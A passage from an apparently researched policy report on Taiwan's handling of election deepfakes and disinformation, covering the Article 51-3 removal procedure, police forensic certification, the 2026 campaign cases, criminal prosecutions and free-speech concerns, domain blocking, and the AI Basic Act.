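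Prosecutors can use the heavier-sentence clause without a request from the candidate or a certificate obtained through Article 51-3, and the clause has no opening or closing date. But it covers only deepfakes of "candidates", while the removal procedure also covers people who intend to stand. Under that wording, someone who fakes the voice of an undeclared contender may face only the five-year maximum.

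### Three years without a request

*Taiwan's Election Needs a Deepfake Law That Works* (Lin, 2026) reports that the CEC had received no requests as of May 2026. The figure became public because Eddy Yen-Ting Lin urged the commission's open-data advisory group to disclose it, and Taiwanese press coverage in late September confirmed it. The count should be fairly reliable because candidates must send the election authorities a copy of every request.

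No platform had received a request, so the CEC had fined none for ignoring one. This does not show how often candidates turned to the police, since some may have asked for an examination and received an inconclusive answer, or obtained a certificate and gone no further. No one had challenged the rules in court, whereas a US federal judge has blocked two comparable Californian laws.

Lin's explanation begins with the small number of people the rules protect and the short time for which they apply. The election notice usually appears 40 to 120 days before the vote, while influence operations continue all year. Applying those two limits to well-known fakes gives the following result:

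| Deepfake or alleged deepfake | Date | Could the target have applied? |
|---|---|---|
| Voice of Ko Wen-je accusing Lai Ching-te | August 2023 | No, too early |
| Tsai Ing-wen promoting digital currencies | November 2023 | No, not a candidate |
| Lai appearing to endorse KMT–TPP cooperation | November 2023 | Yes |
| Sex video said to show the legislator Lo Chih-cheng | January 2024 | Yes |
| Tsai endorsing the recall of legislators | 2025 | No, not a party to a recall |
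| Hau Lung-bin kissing a city councillor | Autumn 2025 | No, a party's internal election |
| Lai's voice in a satirical video about contaminated cooking oil | July 2026 | No, not a candidate |

Lin's main example is the case of Ko, who was already running for president in mid-August 2023. The notice usually comes no earlier than 120 days before the vote, which for the election of 13 January 2024 was 15 September, a month too late for him.

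Tsai was the most visible politician on the island and a natural subject for fakes, but she had no rights under either act because she was not on the ballot. Likewise, Lai was not standing in the 2026 local elections, so he could not have used Article 51-3 against any of the similar videos that mocked him. The rules protect candidates against fakes of themselves. They do not cover a fake in which a popular non-candidate endorses or attacks someone on the ballot, although it may affect voters just as much.

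Lin's argument is convincing, but it does not explain the two cases in which the target could have applied. The presidential act gives independent hopefuls 45 days after the notice to collect signatures, and the official campaign lasts 28 days, so the notice for the January 2024 election must have appeared by about the start of November. Lai was therefore eligible when the doctored clip of his remarks circulated that month. Lo was eligible too. On 3 January 2024, ten days before the vote, he said a sex video circulating online was a manipulated deepfake, according to Focus Taiwan's *ELECTION 2024/DPP lawmaker claims to have fallen victim to deep fake porn* (2024). The CEC counted no removal request from either case.

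Both men had other ways to respond. The clip of Lai came from a live broadcast, so his party could point to the original without waiting for the police. Taiwan has separate laws against sexual deepfakes, which would have suited Lo's complaint better. A candidate can also report a clip under the platform's rules, hold a press conference or file a criminal complaint, and none of these requires a forensic report. The official procedure offered a legally binding deadline but required more work at the busiest time of a campaign.

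The CEC used an informal route. In the nine days after the presidential election it filed 95 complaints with TikTok about false or misleading election content, having filed only 10 before the vote, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan’s CEC battles misinformation on TikTok* (2024). By 22 January 2024, TikTok had removed 54 of the 105 posts and was still dealing with the rest. The CEC sent these complaints through contact channels that platforms had set up under their own community rules, and they covered misleading content in general. Article 51-3 could not have replaced them, partly because its window had closed before the CEC sent the last 95.

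The informal route is easier to use, but the platform decides what to remove. The CEC could only ask TikTok to apply its own rules, while a candidate with a police certificate can threaten a fine of up to NT$10 million.

### What the police can certify

The legal definition requires a clip to be both false and convincing. Lin objects that the act gives no objective standard for what counts as convincing and leaves the police, instead of a court, to decide whether a clip is satire or deception. Laboratory staff can look for traces of editing or speech synthesis, but they are poorly placed to answer that question, because the quality of a voice clone does not determine whether viewers take it seriously. For example, the speaker in the cooking-oil video sounded almost exactly like Lai but introduced himself as benzopyrene, a carcinogen.

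Forensic examination cannot always show that a clip is fake. In 2023 a video appeared to show Cheng Wen-tsan, then vice-premier, entering a hotel room with a woman, and the police said they could not conclusively establish that it was fake. Under Article 51-3, a platform has to act only on a clip that the police have identified as a deepfake, so it would not have had to act on this one, just as if the police had found it genuine. This rule keeps candidates from using the procedure to suppress authentic footage, but it also gives them no help when the police are uncertain.

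Examinations can also take time; the one of the Ko recording took nine days. At a committee hearing on 16 July 2026, the KMT legislator Hsu Hsin-ying complained that only the Criminal Investigation Bureau (CIB), in Taipei, had the forensic software. She said candidates would go to their nearest police station, where officers had neither the skills nor the equipment to help them. Hsu, who was herself running for Hsinchu County magistrate, asked what would happen if more than a hundred cases arrived on one day in the last week before the election, CNEWS reported.

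Her concern was reasonable. The elections had 19,100 candidates, so if one in a hundred had applied that week, the bureau would have received 191 applications. That rush does not seem to have happened. Police found only 21 deepfakes during the campaign, 13 of which involved the election act (林, 2026, *選舉期間警受理假訊息316案 移送188件、多集中FB與Threads*). The low number is weak evidence that the bureau could have handled a heavier load, because its capacity was never tested. Some local candidates may also not have applied because they did not know the service existed.

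### The reporting site and Shen's 73 minutes

Before the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) set up its election deepfake reporting site, a candidate had to write to each platform and send a copy to the election commission. On the site, the candidate verifies their identity and uploads the police report. The ministry, which has direct channels to Meta, Google, LINE and TikTok, checks the documents, forwards the removal request and notifies the commission. The legal conditions, including the police report, stayed the same.

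The first known requests came from Puma Shen's campaign in Taipei. In a faked recording, an imitation of his voice admitted to taking kickbacks on American arms purchases through Kuma Academy, a civil-defence training group he co-founded. According to SETN, the voice said that a trip to the United States had been about business all along. On the day the recording spread, the interior minister, Liu Shyh-fang, urged candidates to send such material straight to the National Police Agency.

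The sequence below combines the campaign's account, in SETN's *AI深偽沈伯洋聲音！數發部與Meta「73分鐘」通報＋下架假訊息* (2026), with the prosecutors' account of the first night, reported by 詹 (2026), in *散播沈伯洋收回扣深偽影音！ 桃檢火速起訴求刑1年*:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 October, after midnight | A man sees the recording on a Facebook page and downloads it |
| 30 October, about 00:30 | He posts it on Threads, for which prosecutors later indict him |
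| 30 October | Shen's campaign reports a deepfake post on Threads |
| 31 October | The post comes down |
| 5 November, 11:43 | With a police report in hand, the campaign files a request about another video, on Facebook Reels |
| Within three minutes | MODA finishes its check, asks Meta to remove the video and notifies the election commission |
| 5 November, 12:56 | Meta removes the video |

The campaign said removal took 73 minutes from filing, which it called a record. Its spokesperson said campaigns used to fear that election day would pass before the official letters had gone back and forth, and that the site had cut the process from several days to about an hour. Neither Meta nor MODA has published an account to check these times against, but the campaign had little reason to misstate them, since either could have corrected it.

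The 73 minutes do not include the slowest part of the process, which was getting the police report. The campaign did not say when the Reels video appeared, when it applied for the examination or how long the police took. Its first case gives a rough idea. If the report of 30 October followed the full procedure, the police must have examined that recording in less than a day, because it had begun spreading on Threads only after midnight, compared with nine days in Ko's case.

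The second case may have taken much longer. Prosecutors found that the kickback recording was already on Facebook on the night of 30 October. If the Reels video used the same recording, the fake had been on Facebook for about six and a half days when Meta removed the video. If the video used a different recording, we don't know how long that recording was online.

The site can check an identity and a certificate in three minutes, but that is hardly enough time to judge a recording, so it depends entirely on the police for that judgment. This is probably the right division of work, because a ministry in a DPP-led government would invite accusations of bias if it ruled on clips of candidates. A similar success by a KMT or TPP candidate would do more to reassure the opposition than a second DPP success.

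Shen's case was also unusually favourable. He is a professional disinformation researcher, his race was the most prominent in the country and his staff knew the procedure. A candidate for village chief has the same rights but may have no staff at all. Even Shen's campaign had to file separate reports, six days apart, for videos on two services that Meta owns. At that rate, the procedure suits a small number of damaging clips but could not keep up with more than 500 comparable videos, even if everyone shown in them could apply.

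### Did the Changhua request count?

Seven weeks before Shen's first report, another DPP candidate had invoked the two-day deadline. Chen Su-yueh, a legislator running for Changhua County magistrate, appeared in a faked video that someone had paid to promote on Facebook and Threads, Newtalk reported. According to the local outlet 三星傳媒, two other contenders in the video complained about how hard the election was, and a voice like Chen's said she could win it lying down. Her campaign said she had never made the remark.

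The campaign reported the video to the police on 9 September 2026. The next day it held a press conference with four lawyers and announced that it had written to the platforms, demanding that they remove the video within two days under the election act. According to the local outlet 互傳媒, the documents it showed reporters were a police receipt and its own comparison of the material.

On this evidence, the letter was not a valid request under Article 51-3. A receipt proves only that somebody reported a crime. The two-day deadline begins when the platform receives a request with forensic examination findings, and the campaign mentioned none. It had reported the video only the day before, so a finished examination was possible but unlikely. Press coverage in late September, more than two weeks after the letter, also suggests the request was not valid, because the official count was still zero.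 The platforms may still have removed the video under their own rules, but the CEC could not have fined them for refusing.

The application period was almost certainly open, because candidates had already been registering in the first days of September, which normally happens after the election notice. The campaign had four lawyers, yet it seems to have taken the criminal route when it wanted the content removed. The two procedures are easy to confuse because both begin with the police, but the criminal route starts with a report of an offence, while the removal procedure starts with an application for an examination, which has its own form and fee. On 11 November the police were still explaining to the public that they should apply for the examination first and then use the reporting site, according to SETN's *候選人根本沒說過！AI深偽影片盯上選舉 警狂抓「219件、176人送辦」* (2026).

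Because the video was a paid advertisement, Chen also had a possible remedy that did not require proving the video was a deepfake. Campaign advertisements must show who placed them and who paid for them. If the video counted as one and lacked that information, the platform had broken the law whether or not the voice was real. Officials could probably establish that breach faster than a forensic laboratory could analyze the audio.

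### How many requests were there?

Official figures are not readily available for how many requests candidates made in autumn 2026, how many the platforms refused, or the median time to removal. The only confirmed successes are the two removals that Shen's campaign announced, and its description of the first is too brief to establish that the removal went through every legal step. The true number of removals could be higher, since most candidates would have no reason to publicise one, especially if few voters had seen the clip.

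The police figure of 21 deepfakes cannot substitute for a count of requests, because one deepfake can appear in dozens of posts and lead to many requests, or to none if the target does not ask. Police also find deepfakes while investigating crimes, without any application from a candidate.

The CEC's count may have become harder to compile. Before 2026 the relevant votes were for the presidency, the legislature and recalls, all of which the commission supervises directly. The November elections also filled thousands of township and village posts, which county commissions administer, and those commissions would receive the copies of requests from these races. MODA could provide a better figure because it has a record of everything filed through its site. The most useful record would show when each candidate found the clip, applied for the test, received the result and got the clip removed.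 At present only the time between result and removal is known, and only for one video.

### Labels and the plans for a new law

MODA has been working on a remedy that would not depend on candidates. Since the start of 2026 it has been asking platforms to label AI-generated images and video clearly, according to Newtalk's *數發部擬推3機制 促Meta等平台落實AI生成影像標示* (2026). Users would declare AI content when they upload it. If they did not, the platform would scan for the hidden marks that many AI tools leave in a file and add the label itself. The government, users and the people shown could report anything the scan missed. By late October Google had made the most progress, Meta was still adjusting its systems, and LINE was to begin with public content such as advertisements.

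Labels would help Tsai or Lai as much as any candidate, at any time of year. They would be least useful against a determined opponent, who would not declare the fake and could strip out the hidden mark, as the ministry acknowledges. LINE also excludes private chats, which are an important channel. SETN reported that in October 2026 a faked video about the private life of Liu Chien-kuo, a candidate in Yunlin County, spread through local chat groups, and that county prosecutors opened a case. Removal requests are not much use in private chats either, because the candidate may never see the message and the platform may not be able to find every copy.

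On 3 December, five days after the vote, the interior ministry announced that it would review the election act and the Political Parties Act. Liu Shyh-fang said that deepfakes, false information and coordinated accounts had shown that the law could be improved. The ministry will also work with other ministries to study a mechanism for mandatory removal and some form of identity verification, SETN reported.

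It is not clear what "mandatory removal" would add, because Article 51-3 already requires removal once the police have certified a deepfake. A stronger rule would have to change one of the existing conditions. It could shorten the deadline, allow an official to start the process, protect people who are not candidates, or require platforms to hide a clip while the police examine it. Temporary hiding would address the delay during the police examination, which the 73-minute figure excludes. It would also allow a candidate to suppress a genuine recording for several days, which in the final week could have the same effect as permanent removal.

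Protecting more people is less risky because it would leave the forensic test in place. It would have helped Tsai in 2025, when a fake of her appeared in a recall campaign in which she was not a candidate. Extending the period to the whole year would have let Ko apply in August 2023, although he would still have had to wait for the examiners. Neither change would allow the removal of a clip like Cheng's, for which the forensic result was inconclusive.

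Identity verification might make it harder to open accounts in bulk, such as the thousands that officials reported to Meta before the vote, but it would also affect people who have lawful reasons to speak anonymously. The ministry has not said whether verification would apply to every user or only to advertisers, whom the law already requires platforms to check.

Any amendment will need votes from the KMT or the TPP. The legislature voted on the 2023 amendments less than six months after the ministry's draft, so there is enough time before the next presidential election, due in January 2028, if the parties can agree.

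## When do police and prosecutors act on political content, and what does it cost free speech?

Article 51-3 sets out a procedure for removing a clip, while criminal law applies to the person who made or shared it and also covers written claims, photographs and leaflets. During the 2026 campaign, police opened 316 cases of election disinformation, few of which involved deepfakes, and referred 249 people to the judicial authorities. The authorities have not published how many cases ended in conviction, so people outside government cannot tell how often the police were right to act.

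### The offences

Four provisions matter most for political content:

- **Article 104** of the election act covers harmful falsehoods meant to sway a vote. Insults and opinions fall outside it because they are not statements of fact.
- **Defamation** is a crime under the Criminal Code all year round and protects people who are not running for office. According to the law professor Hui-Chieh Su, in *The Free Speech Recession Hits Home*, the constitutional court has upheld criminal punishment for it.
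- **Forgery** can apply to a faked voice because the Criminal Code treats some recordings as documents. Prosecutors call such a fake a forged "quasi-private document".
- **Article 63** of the Social Order Maintenance Act, which dates from 1991, penalises rumours that disturb the public peace. It is an administrative rule, and Su describes it as the one agencies use most often against false speech.

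In 2019 and 2020 the legislature also raised the penalties for false information about certain subjects, including disasters, food safety, the military and COVID-19. Su finds that between 2015 and 2022 the maximum penalties generally rose, but the types of forbidden speech did not increase.

Prosecutors can often choose between these offences, and the choice affects the outcome. One Taipei man merged a photograph of Puma Shen with one of a naked woman in what looked like a drug-taking scene. SETN reported in October 2026 that prosecutors treated this as aggravated defamation and deferred the prosecution because the man had confessed, deleted the post, published an apology and obtained Shen's forgiveness. A candidate's forgiveness should count for less under Article 104, which protects voters as well as the candidate.

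### Malicious, false and harmful

Under the cabinet's shorter test, officials should pursue information that is malicious, false and harmful (惡、假、害). In July 2026 the interior ministry told the legislature that every police department had to set up a disinformation unit and apply this test, CNEWS reported.

The test is close to the wording of Article 104, which requires an electoral motive, an untrue claim and likely damage. Read strictly, it protects people who make honest mistakes or publish embarrassing truths. But while an officer can often find out within a day whether a claim is false, malice usually becomes clear only after police question the person and read their messages. An officer who applies the test at the start of a case therefore has to guess at malice.

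The KMT legislator Hsu Hsin-ying made a similar objection at the July hearing. She asked how ordinary officers could distinguish free speech from malicious falsehood in a few hours, when prosecutors and judges may need months. She feared that one political camp would use the police against another. She also objected to officials publishing corrections before an investigation has finished, and asked the ministry for specific, politically neutral rules on such corrections.

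How well her second objection holds depends on what the post is about. A false post about polling hours needs an immediate official correction, which harms no party. But if the police announce in the last week of a campaign that an accusation against a candidate is false, they take a side in a dispute that a court may later decide differently.

To concentrate expertise, the Supreme Prosecutors Office ordered every district office to set up a centre for major disinformation cases and gave the Taipei office responsibility for deepfake cases of national importance. According to the news site ETtoday, a head prosecutor and three colleagues staff the Taipei centre, with contact points at the Investigation Bureau and the Criminal Investigation Bureau. On 3 June the Supreme Prosecutors Office met the Central Election Commission, the digital ministry and the Taiwan Network Information Center, which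 manages the island's domain names. They discussed a common procedure for examining and removing deepfakes, blocking domains and publishing corrections.

### What the police counted

Police announced their running total several times during the campaign. The figures below come from SETN, Newtalk, the public broadcaster PTS and a newspaper column.

| Date announced | Cases | Cases referred | People referred |
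|---|---|---|---|
| 4 November (to the end of October) | 184 | 112 | 153 |
| 11 November | 219 | – | 176 |
| 18 November (to 16 November) | 251 | 145 | 193 |
| 3 December | 316 | 188 | 249 |

These counts cover all election disinformation, not only deepfakes, though SETN put the figure of 219 under a headline about AI videos targeting the election. 林 reports that the final announcement gave only 21 deepfakes, 13 of them involving the election act. Even 21 may be too high, because 東森美洲電視's *查賄移送逾1712人！內政部點名2亂象擬修法* (2026) describes it as the number of forensic examinations the police accepted. If all 13 election-act cases are among the 316, deepfakes made up about 4 per cent of the total.

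Most of the rest were small and local. Newtalk's *全國選舉假訊息共受理251件 直轄市長占14件* (2026) breaks down the 251 cases recorded by mid-November. Village and borough chief races accounted for 78, and council races in the six largest cities for 59. The mayoral races in those cities accounted for only 14, but that is more than two per race, and most of the thousands of village races had none. About two-thirds of the cases were online, mainly on Facebook and Threads. The others were mostly anonymous smear letters, campaign leaflets and slander.

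For the 2022 local elections, police recorded 173 cases and referred 152 of them, involving 212 people. In 2026 they opened 83 per cent more cases but referred only 24 per cent more, so the share they referred fell from 88 to 59 per cent. Some of the 2026 investigations were probably unfinished on 3 December, which would explain part of the fall. Online cases may also be harder to solve, and by mid-November these had risen by 79 per cent while offline cases had barely changed. People may also now be complaining to the police about weaker cases.

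Disinformation is still a minor part of election policing. In the same campaign, police referred 1,712 people for vote buying, including 916 candidates, according to 東森美洲電視. Police counted foreign interference separately, at nine cases involving 47 people.

### What happens after referral

A referral means the police suspect someone of a crime. The columnist 高 (2026), in *高思安》選舉假訊息查了184件 誰來確保沒有查錯人？*, points out that a referral is not an indictment and an indictment is not a conviction. Police had announced how many cases they referred by the end of October, but not how many of them had been dropped by prosecutors or decided by courts. 高 fears that this rewards officers for the number of referrals instead of the quality of the evidence, and wants the authorities to publish figures for every stage, broken down by type of offence.

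National conviction and acquittal rates for election disinformation are not readily available. The 2026 cases are too recent, but prosecutors and courts have had four years to deal with the 152 cases referred in 2022. The justice ministry could publish the results of those cases, which would show whether Article 104 mostly leads to convictions for deliberate lies or to investigations that end without a conviction.

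The closest research, a study by Chun-Yuan Lin cited by Su, examined rulings under the rumour clause of the Social Order Maintenance Act from 2007 to July 2020. It found that courts were more likely to impose a penalty when the false information concerned COVID-19. This suggests that judges consider how dangerous a rumour is in the circumstances, but it is weak evidence of how they treat attacks on politicians.

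An investigation can also deter people from posting even if it doesn't lead to a conviction. The person investigated may have their phone seized, pay a lawyer and wait months for a decision. Others who hear about the case may decide not to post at all, which statistics don't show.

### A repost and a satire

Two cases from 2026 show how widely the authorities' response can vary. Both involved an imitation of a DPP politician's voice.

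| | Shen recording | Cooking-oil video |
|---|---|---|
| Voice imitated | Puma Shen, a candidate | President Lai Ching-te, who was not standing |
| What the voice said | He had taken kickbacks on arms purchases | It was benzopyrene, a carcinogen |
| Presented as | A secretly made private recording | A trailer for a protest rally |
| Person approached | A man who reposted it | The producer, who had put his name to it |
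| First contact | Arrest with a warrant, the same day | Visit to his home, the next day |
| Suspected offence | Article 104 | Forging a quasi-private document |
| Result | Indictment, with one year in prison sought | Preliminary file, with no named defendant |

Prosecutors say the man in the first case, a 49-year-old Taoyuan resident, copied the recording from Facebook to Threads early on 30 October without checking it. He did not make it himself. SETN reports that investigators had identified him by about one o'clock that afternoon. 詹 reports that prosecutors asked the court to detain him without outside contact, but the court released him on bail of NT$100,000 and barred him from leaving the country. Prosecutors announced the indictment on 20 November, eight days before the vote. They said they were seeking a year in prison because he had badly damaged a candidate's reputation and helped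 false information disrupt the election.

The case for prosecuting him is fairly strong. The recording accused a candidate of a serious crime, the subtitles described it as a private recording, and the vote was a month away. The charge carries a maximum of seven years, so the sentence prosecutors requested is near the bottom of the range. The evidence of intent is weaker if the main fact against him is that he failed to check the recording. Such carelessness is common and does not by itself show that he wanted to defeat a candidate with a lie. His other posts or the phone investigators seized may show more.

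Investigators in this case found the reposter in about 12 hours, but by the time of the indictment they still had not identified the person who made the recording. Police also struggled to identify the people behind accounts that spread supposed sexual images of a candidate. They traced the accounts to addresses in South Korea, India and Singapore, but the users had hidden behind VPNs and foreign servers. If that pattern is common, Taiwanese people who share foreign-made material will face most of the prosecutions. Police warnings also focus on sharing. 張 (2026), in *選舉倒數10天！假訊息案件激增 刑事局公布6大常見選舉假訊息*, reports that ten days before the vote, police told people not to forward unverified messages, because doing so might break the law, and to check doubtful ones with the fact-checking groups.

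The producer in the second case is Wei Chun-yu, former head of the KMT's new-media department. His team released the video on 24 July to promote a rally the next day. The rally was over cooking oil in which a manufacturer's own tests had found too much benzopyrene. On the day of the rally, officers from the Criminal Investigation Bureau visited his home. The bureau said it had acted on a complaint that the video used AI to imitate the president's voice. On 28 July the Taipei prosecutors opened a preliminary file for forgery, according to TVBS News. The video stayed online.

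### The argument over the oil video

The KMT called the visit "checking the water meter", slang for police coming to someone's door over a post. Its communications chief, Chen I-hsin, argued that the video was unlikely to mislead anyone and was protected political satire, 台灣好新聞 reported. He asked what law the officers had relied on and whether they had finished a forensic examination of the video before asking for its removal. Taipei's mayor, Chiang Wan-an, who was running for re-election against Shen, said he had asked Wei's team to make the video. He told Newtalk that ordinary people would not think the president was speaking, and that the government had chosen to act on the day of the rally to create a chilling effect.

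The interior ministry told the legislature that police have a duty to check when someone uses deepfakes to impersonate others, spread falsehoods and affect public order. It said police had not used coercive measures, forced Wei to remove the video or limited what he could say, according to SETN. The minister, Liu Shyh-fang, said that Taiwan protects free speech but that nobody could accept forging another person's voice (Newtalk).

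The DPP went further and said the video broke the law. According to the party, whose account 台灣好新聞 also carried, using AI to imitate someone without consent is forgery if the result could be confused with reality, and the Supreme Court already treats a voiceprint as personal data. The party also accused its opponents of double standards, because Ko Wen-je's party went to the police over the fake recording of him in 2023, and a city councillor did the same over the video of her and Hau Lung-bin in 2025. ETtoday also reports that the KMT legislator Lu Ming-che had filed a complaint over an AI imitation of his voice.

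These examples support the DPP's case less than the party suggests. The recording of Ko was presented to newsrooms as a genuine leak, and whoever made it wanted people to believe it. In the oil video, a carcinogen introduces itself in the president's voice. The DPP's own definition of forgery depends on whether the imitation could be confused with reality, so Chiang seems to be right on this point. The minister's argument avoids the problem by treating the unauthorised use of a voice as wrong whether or not anyone is deceived. That may be a good reason to let the person sue, but as a rule for police it would put much ordinary political comedy at risk.

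Chen Chih-hsiung, dean of the law school at National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University, defended an investigation on other grounds. He accepted that people may normally criticise and mock politicians, but said that faking a head of state's voice could be a matter of national security. He cited the deepfake early in Russia's war on Ukraine in which President Zelensky appeared to tell Ukrainians to surrender. He also thought the video might break the election act, since parties had already chosen many of their candidates, SETN reported.

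The Zelensky example shows why a state needs to identify a fake president quickly, but that video copied the format of a real address and gave an order. The election argument is also difficult. Lai was not a candidate, so the heavier penalty for deepfakes of candidates would not apply. The ordinary part of Article 104 could apply only if Wei had spread a falsehood to help or defeat a candidate. Chiang's involvement might suggest an electoral motive, but prosecutors would still have to identify the false fact that the carcinogen conveyed.

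The police visit is the hardest part to defend. Wei had put his name to the video, so the police did not need to find out who had made it. They could have examined the clip first, asked prosecutors whether it fitted an offence and written to him. The ministry says the police did not coerce Wei, but a request from two officers at the door can feel like an order, especially to someone without a party's support. Wei's party offered him lawyers, and within two days his team had released another video mocking the visit. An ordinary critic of the government might well have deleted the first video.

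Neither party showed restraint. 台灣大紀元's *AI深偽案延燒！蔣萬安遭告3罪 藍營反告黃偉哲、王定宇* reports that Chiang faced a criminal complaint alleging three offences and the KMT side responded with complaints against two DPP politicians. Each new complaint gives the police another political dispute to investigate.

### Why there is no general platform law

Criminal law can punish the author of a false written story but cannot make a platform remove it. Article 51-3 covers only deepfake sound and images, and for everything else the authorities depend on the platforms' own rules. In 2022 the National Communications Commission tried to fill this gap by proposing the Digital Intermediary Services Act. The draft followed the European Union's Digital Services Act, with different duties for different kinds of online service.

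Under the bill's most disputed provisions, agencies could ask a court to restrict unlawful content and could have a warning attached to it while the court decided. The KMT and much of the public objected that the bill could restrict online speech. According to Su, the DPP quickly shelved it instead of opening a public discussion of how to govern the internet.

The opposition also had reasons to distrust the bill beyond its wording. During martial law, from 1949 to 1987, the state, the army and the KMT, then the ruling party, controlled the island's three television stations, so Taiwanese people of all parties know what official control of news can mean. In 2020, the commission that proposed the bill had refused to renew the licence of the channel CTi News, citing repeated failures to check facts. That decision caused a heated political dispute, and critics were bound to see the commission's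 bill two years later as partisan.

Government requests to platforms continued after the bill was shelved. Su counts 95 removal requests to Twitter in 2021, and the company complied with about 27 per cent of them on average. Su also counts 1,067 requests to Google from the government and courts since 2011. Freedom House later noted a steep rise in government requests to Google and Meta. A platform can refuse these informal requests, which protects speech to some extent. But the person whose post disappears may never learn that an agency asked for its removal, and no judge reviews the request. The 2022 bill would have involved a court in at least some of these decisions.

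The same argument may soon return. After the November 2026 vote, the head of the National Police Agency, Chang Jung-hsing, said the election act's rules on deepfakes left out text and pictures and might need amending. The interior ministry plans to discuss a removal mechanism with other agencies and the platforms. Extending the law to text would be a major change, because a laboratory can often tell whether a voice is synthetic but not whether a written accusation of bribery is true. The legislature would have to choose whether an official, a platform or a judge decides that before an election.

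### Blocked websites

The authorities already have a much stronger tool for websites. Internet providers use the DNS to block sites on a shared list called the DNS Response Policy Zone. According to Freedom House, the Taiwan Network Information Center disclosed in its first transparency report that agencies had put more than 50,000 sites on the list in the first half of 2025. That is about 275 a day, too many to examine each one carefully.

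Many of these are probably scam sites, where a quick block can protect people's money and a mistake does limited harm. But mistakes can also affect innocent people. Freedom House reports that sites hosted on WordPress, a publishing service, briefly became unreachable in 2023–24, probably because of the list. Freedom House calls the system opaque and some of the blocking overbroad, although it still rates Taiwan's internet among the freest in Asia.

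Officials may use domain blocking, a tool for fighting fraud, against disputed political content. They have already used it to block an entire social network, Xiaohongshu. When prosecutors met in June 2026 to discuss election disinformation, domain blocking was also on the agenda, along with forensic tests and corrections. Blocking a fake election commission website would be easy to justify, but blocking a political site over one false article would also hide all its true articles. The centre's totals are a useful start, but people can challenge a block only if they know which agency ordered it, under which law and for how long.

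## What does the AI Basic Act add?

The laws used against scams and election fakes each deal with one kind of harm, while the AI Basic Act (人工智慧基本法) covers AI in general. Nearly all of its 20 short articles give tasks to the government. It gives ministries a shared method for judging the risks of AI and two years to fill the gaps in their own laws. It doesn't authorize fines against companies or give victims a new claim for damages, so its effect on deepfakes depends mostly on what the ministries write by January 2028.

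### From the first bill to the final text

Legislators proposed an AI basic law years before the government did. According to Chang Chung-hsin's *人工智慧基本法與智慧財產權之保護* (2026), 21 legislators, including Hsu Yu-jen, introduced the first bill in May 2019. The TPP proposed its own version in September 2022. The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), the cabinet body for research policy, drafted the government's version and opened a public consultation on 15 July 2024.

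The cabinet handed the bill to the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) in February 2025, then approved a draft and sent it to the legislature on 28 August, according to a ministry work report. Legislators had been holding hearings since April, and the ministry negotiated with them over the legislators' own proposals. The legislature passed the act on 23 December 2025, and the president promulgated it on 14 January 2026.

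Before the vote, JD Supra's *AI Watch* reported that the government's draft included a duty to promote AI, a duty to prevent harm to life, property and national security, and a risk classification by MODA that other agencies would use to write tiered rules. The final text keeps all three of these core provisions, but it calls for "risk-based" rules without mentioning tiers, so a ministry need not grade AI uses on a scale.

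Focus Taiwan's *AI Basic Act passed, tries to balance AI promotion with social welfare* (2025) reported that MODA steered the bill through its last ten months, but the final text makes the NSTC the lead authority. MODA kept responsibility for risk classification. The legislature also attached a resolution requiring the government to assess how AI affects children, human rights and gender equality.

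### What a basic law does

Taiwan has basic laws for several fields, including education and the environment. They set a direction for the government and leave duties and penalties to other statutes. Chang says the AI act turns ethical guidelines into principles of state policy that agencies must follow, and pushes ministries to start on "operative laws" (作用法), the statutes under which officials can order, license or fine. Li and Hsiung write in *AI Watch* that the act imposes no obligations on the private sector.

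The act requires the government to follow seven principles when it promotes AI: sustainable development and well-being, human autonomy, privacy and data governance, security and safety, transparency and explainability, fairness and non-discrimination, and accountability. The transparency principle includes "appropriate" disclosure or labelling of AI output. This principle guides policy and places no duty on a person who posts a video.

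Article 5 comes closest to addressing deepfakes. It requires the government to prevent uses of AI that harm people's lives, freedom or property, and also those that involve false advertising, misleading information or fabrication in breach of other laws. A fabricated video that breaks no existing law, such as plain mockery of a politician, therefore seems to fall outside the clause. Article 16 requires ministries to restrict or ban the uses listed in Article 5, but only with powers they hold under other laws.

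Article 5 also requires clear warnings on AI products that a ministry, after consulting MODA, judges to be high-risk. The sentence setting this requirement begins by mentioning the best interests of children, and Baker McKenzie (2026) reads it as a rule for applications that affect minors. MODA's guidance applies it to every high-risk use. The broader reading would cover tools that criminals use to deceive pensioners.

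Most of the act's other demands are tasks for particular bodies:

| Article | Task | Who | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Strategy committee and national AI development guidelines | Cabinet, with the NSTC as secretariat | Committee first met on 23 June 2026; the NSTC drafts the guidelines |
| 16 | Risk classification framework | MODA | Version 1.0 in force since 7 July 2026 |
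| 16, 18 | Risk-based rules, and repair of laws that conflict with the act or leave gaps | All ministries | Due by 14 January 2028 |
| 17 | Rules on liability for high-risk AI, with remedies, compensation or insurance | Government | No separate deadline |
| 19 | Risk assessments and internal controls for the government's own use of AI | All agencies | Cabinet deadlines of July 2026 for the assessments and one year for the controls |

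Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan to establish national AI strategy committee* (2026) gives the cabinet's own deadlines. Article 17 exempts research until somebody tests it in real conditions or uses it in a product or service. Until ministries write new rules, they must interpret existing law in line with the act, in consultation with the NSTC. That may help an official choose between two readings of a statute, but it probably cannot create a fine where the legislature has not provided one.

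### A scam and an election fake

Suppose a gang runs a Facebook advertisement in which a deepfake of Jensen Huang's face and voice recommends shares. The Fraud Act requires the platform to verify the advertiser and disclose the deepfake, and the AI Basic Act does not change those duties. It adds a procedure, set out in MODA's risk framework, that officials can apply to the case.

An agency first describes the AI use, in this case a tool that copies a public figure's likeness for advertising. It then matches the use to one of 20 types of risk, here "fraud and deepfake misuse". Next it asks whether the use could cause serious harm, ignoring any existing safeguards. The framework's examples of serious harm include deepfakes used to cheat people out of large sums, so the answer would almost certainly be yes. The agency considers the Fraud Act only in the last step, when it judges how much of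 the risk the Act already covers and proposes any further measures.

A finding of high risk would lead to warnings and liability rules. A warning on the tool would do little good, because only the gang would see it. Liability could matter more. *AI Watch* uses the example of a self-driving car to explain that, under existing law, an injured person may be able to claim from the manufacturer under the Consumer Protection Act or from the user under the Civil Code. In a scam, the user is a gang the victim cannot find, and a court may be reluctant to blame the maker of a general video tool for a stranger's crime. A compensation or insurance scheme under Article 17 could pay the victim anyway. The article leaves open who would fund it, and the government would have to design it so that it didn't make people careless with their savings.

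The AI Basic Act would do even less about an election fake. It had been in force for nearly eight months when a doctored paid video of Chen Su-yueh appeared in September 2026, but Newtalk reported that her campaign's lawyers relied on the election act. The AI Basic Act had no provision they could cite in a letter to Meta.

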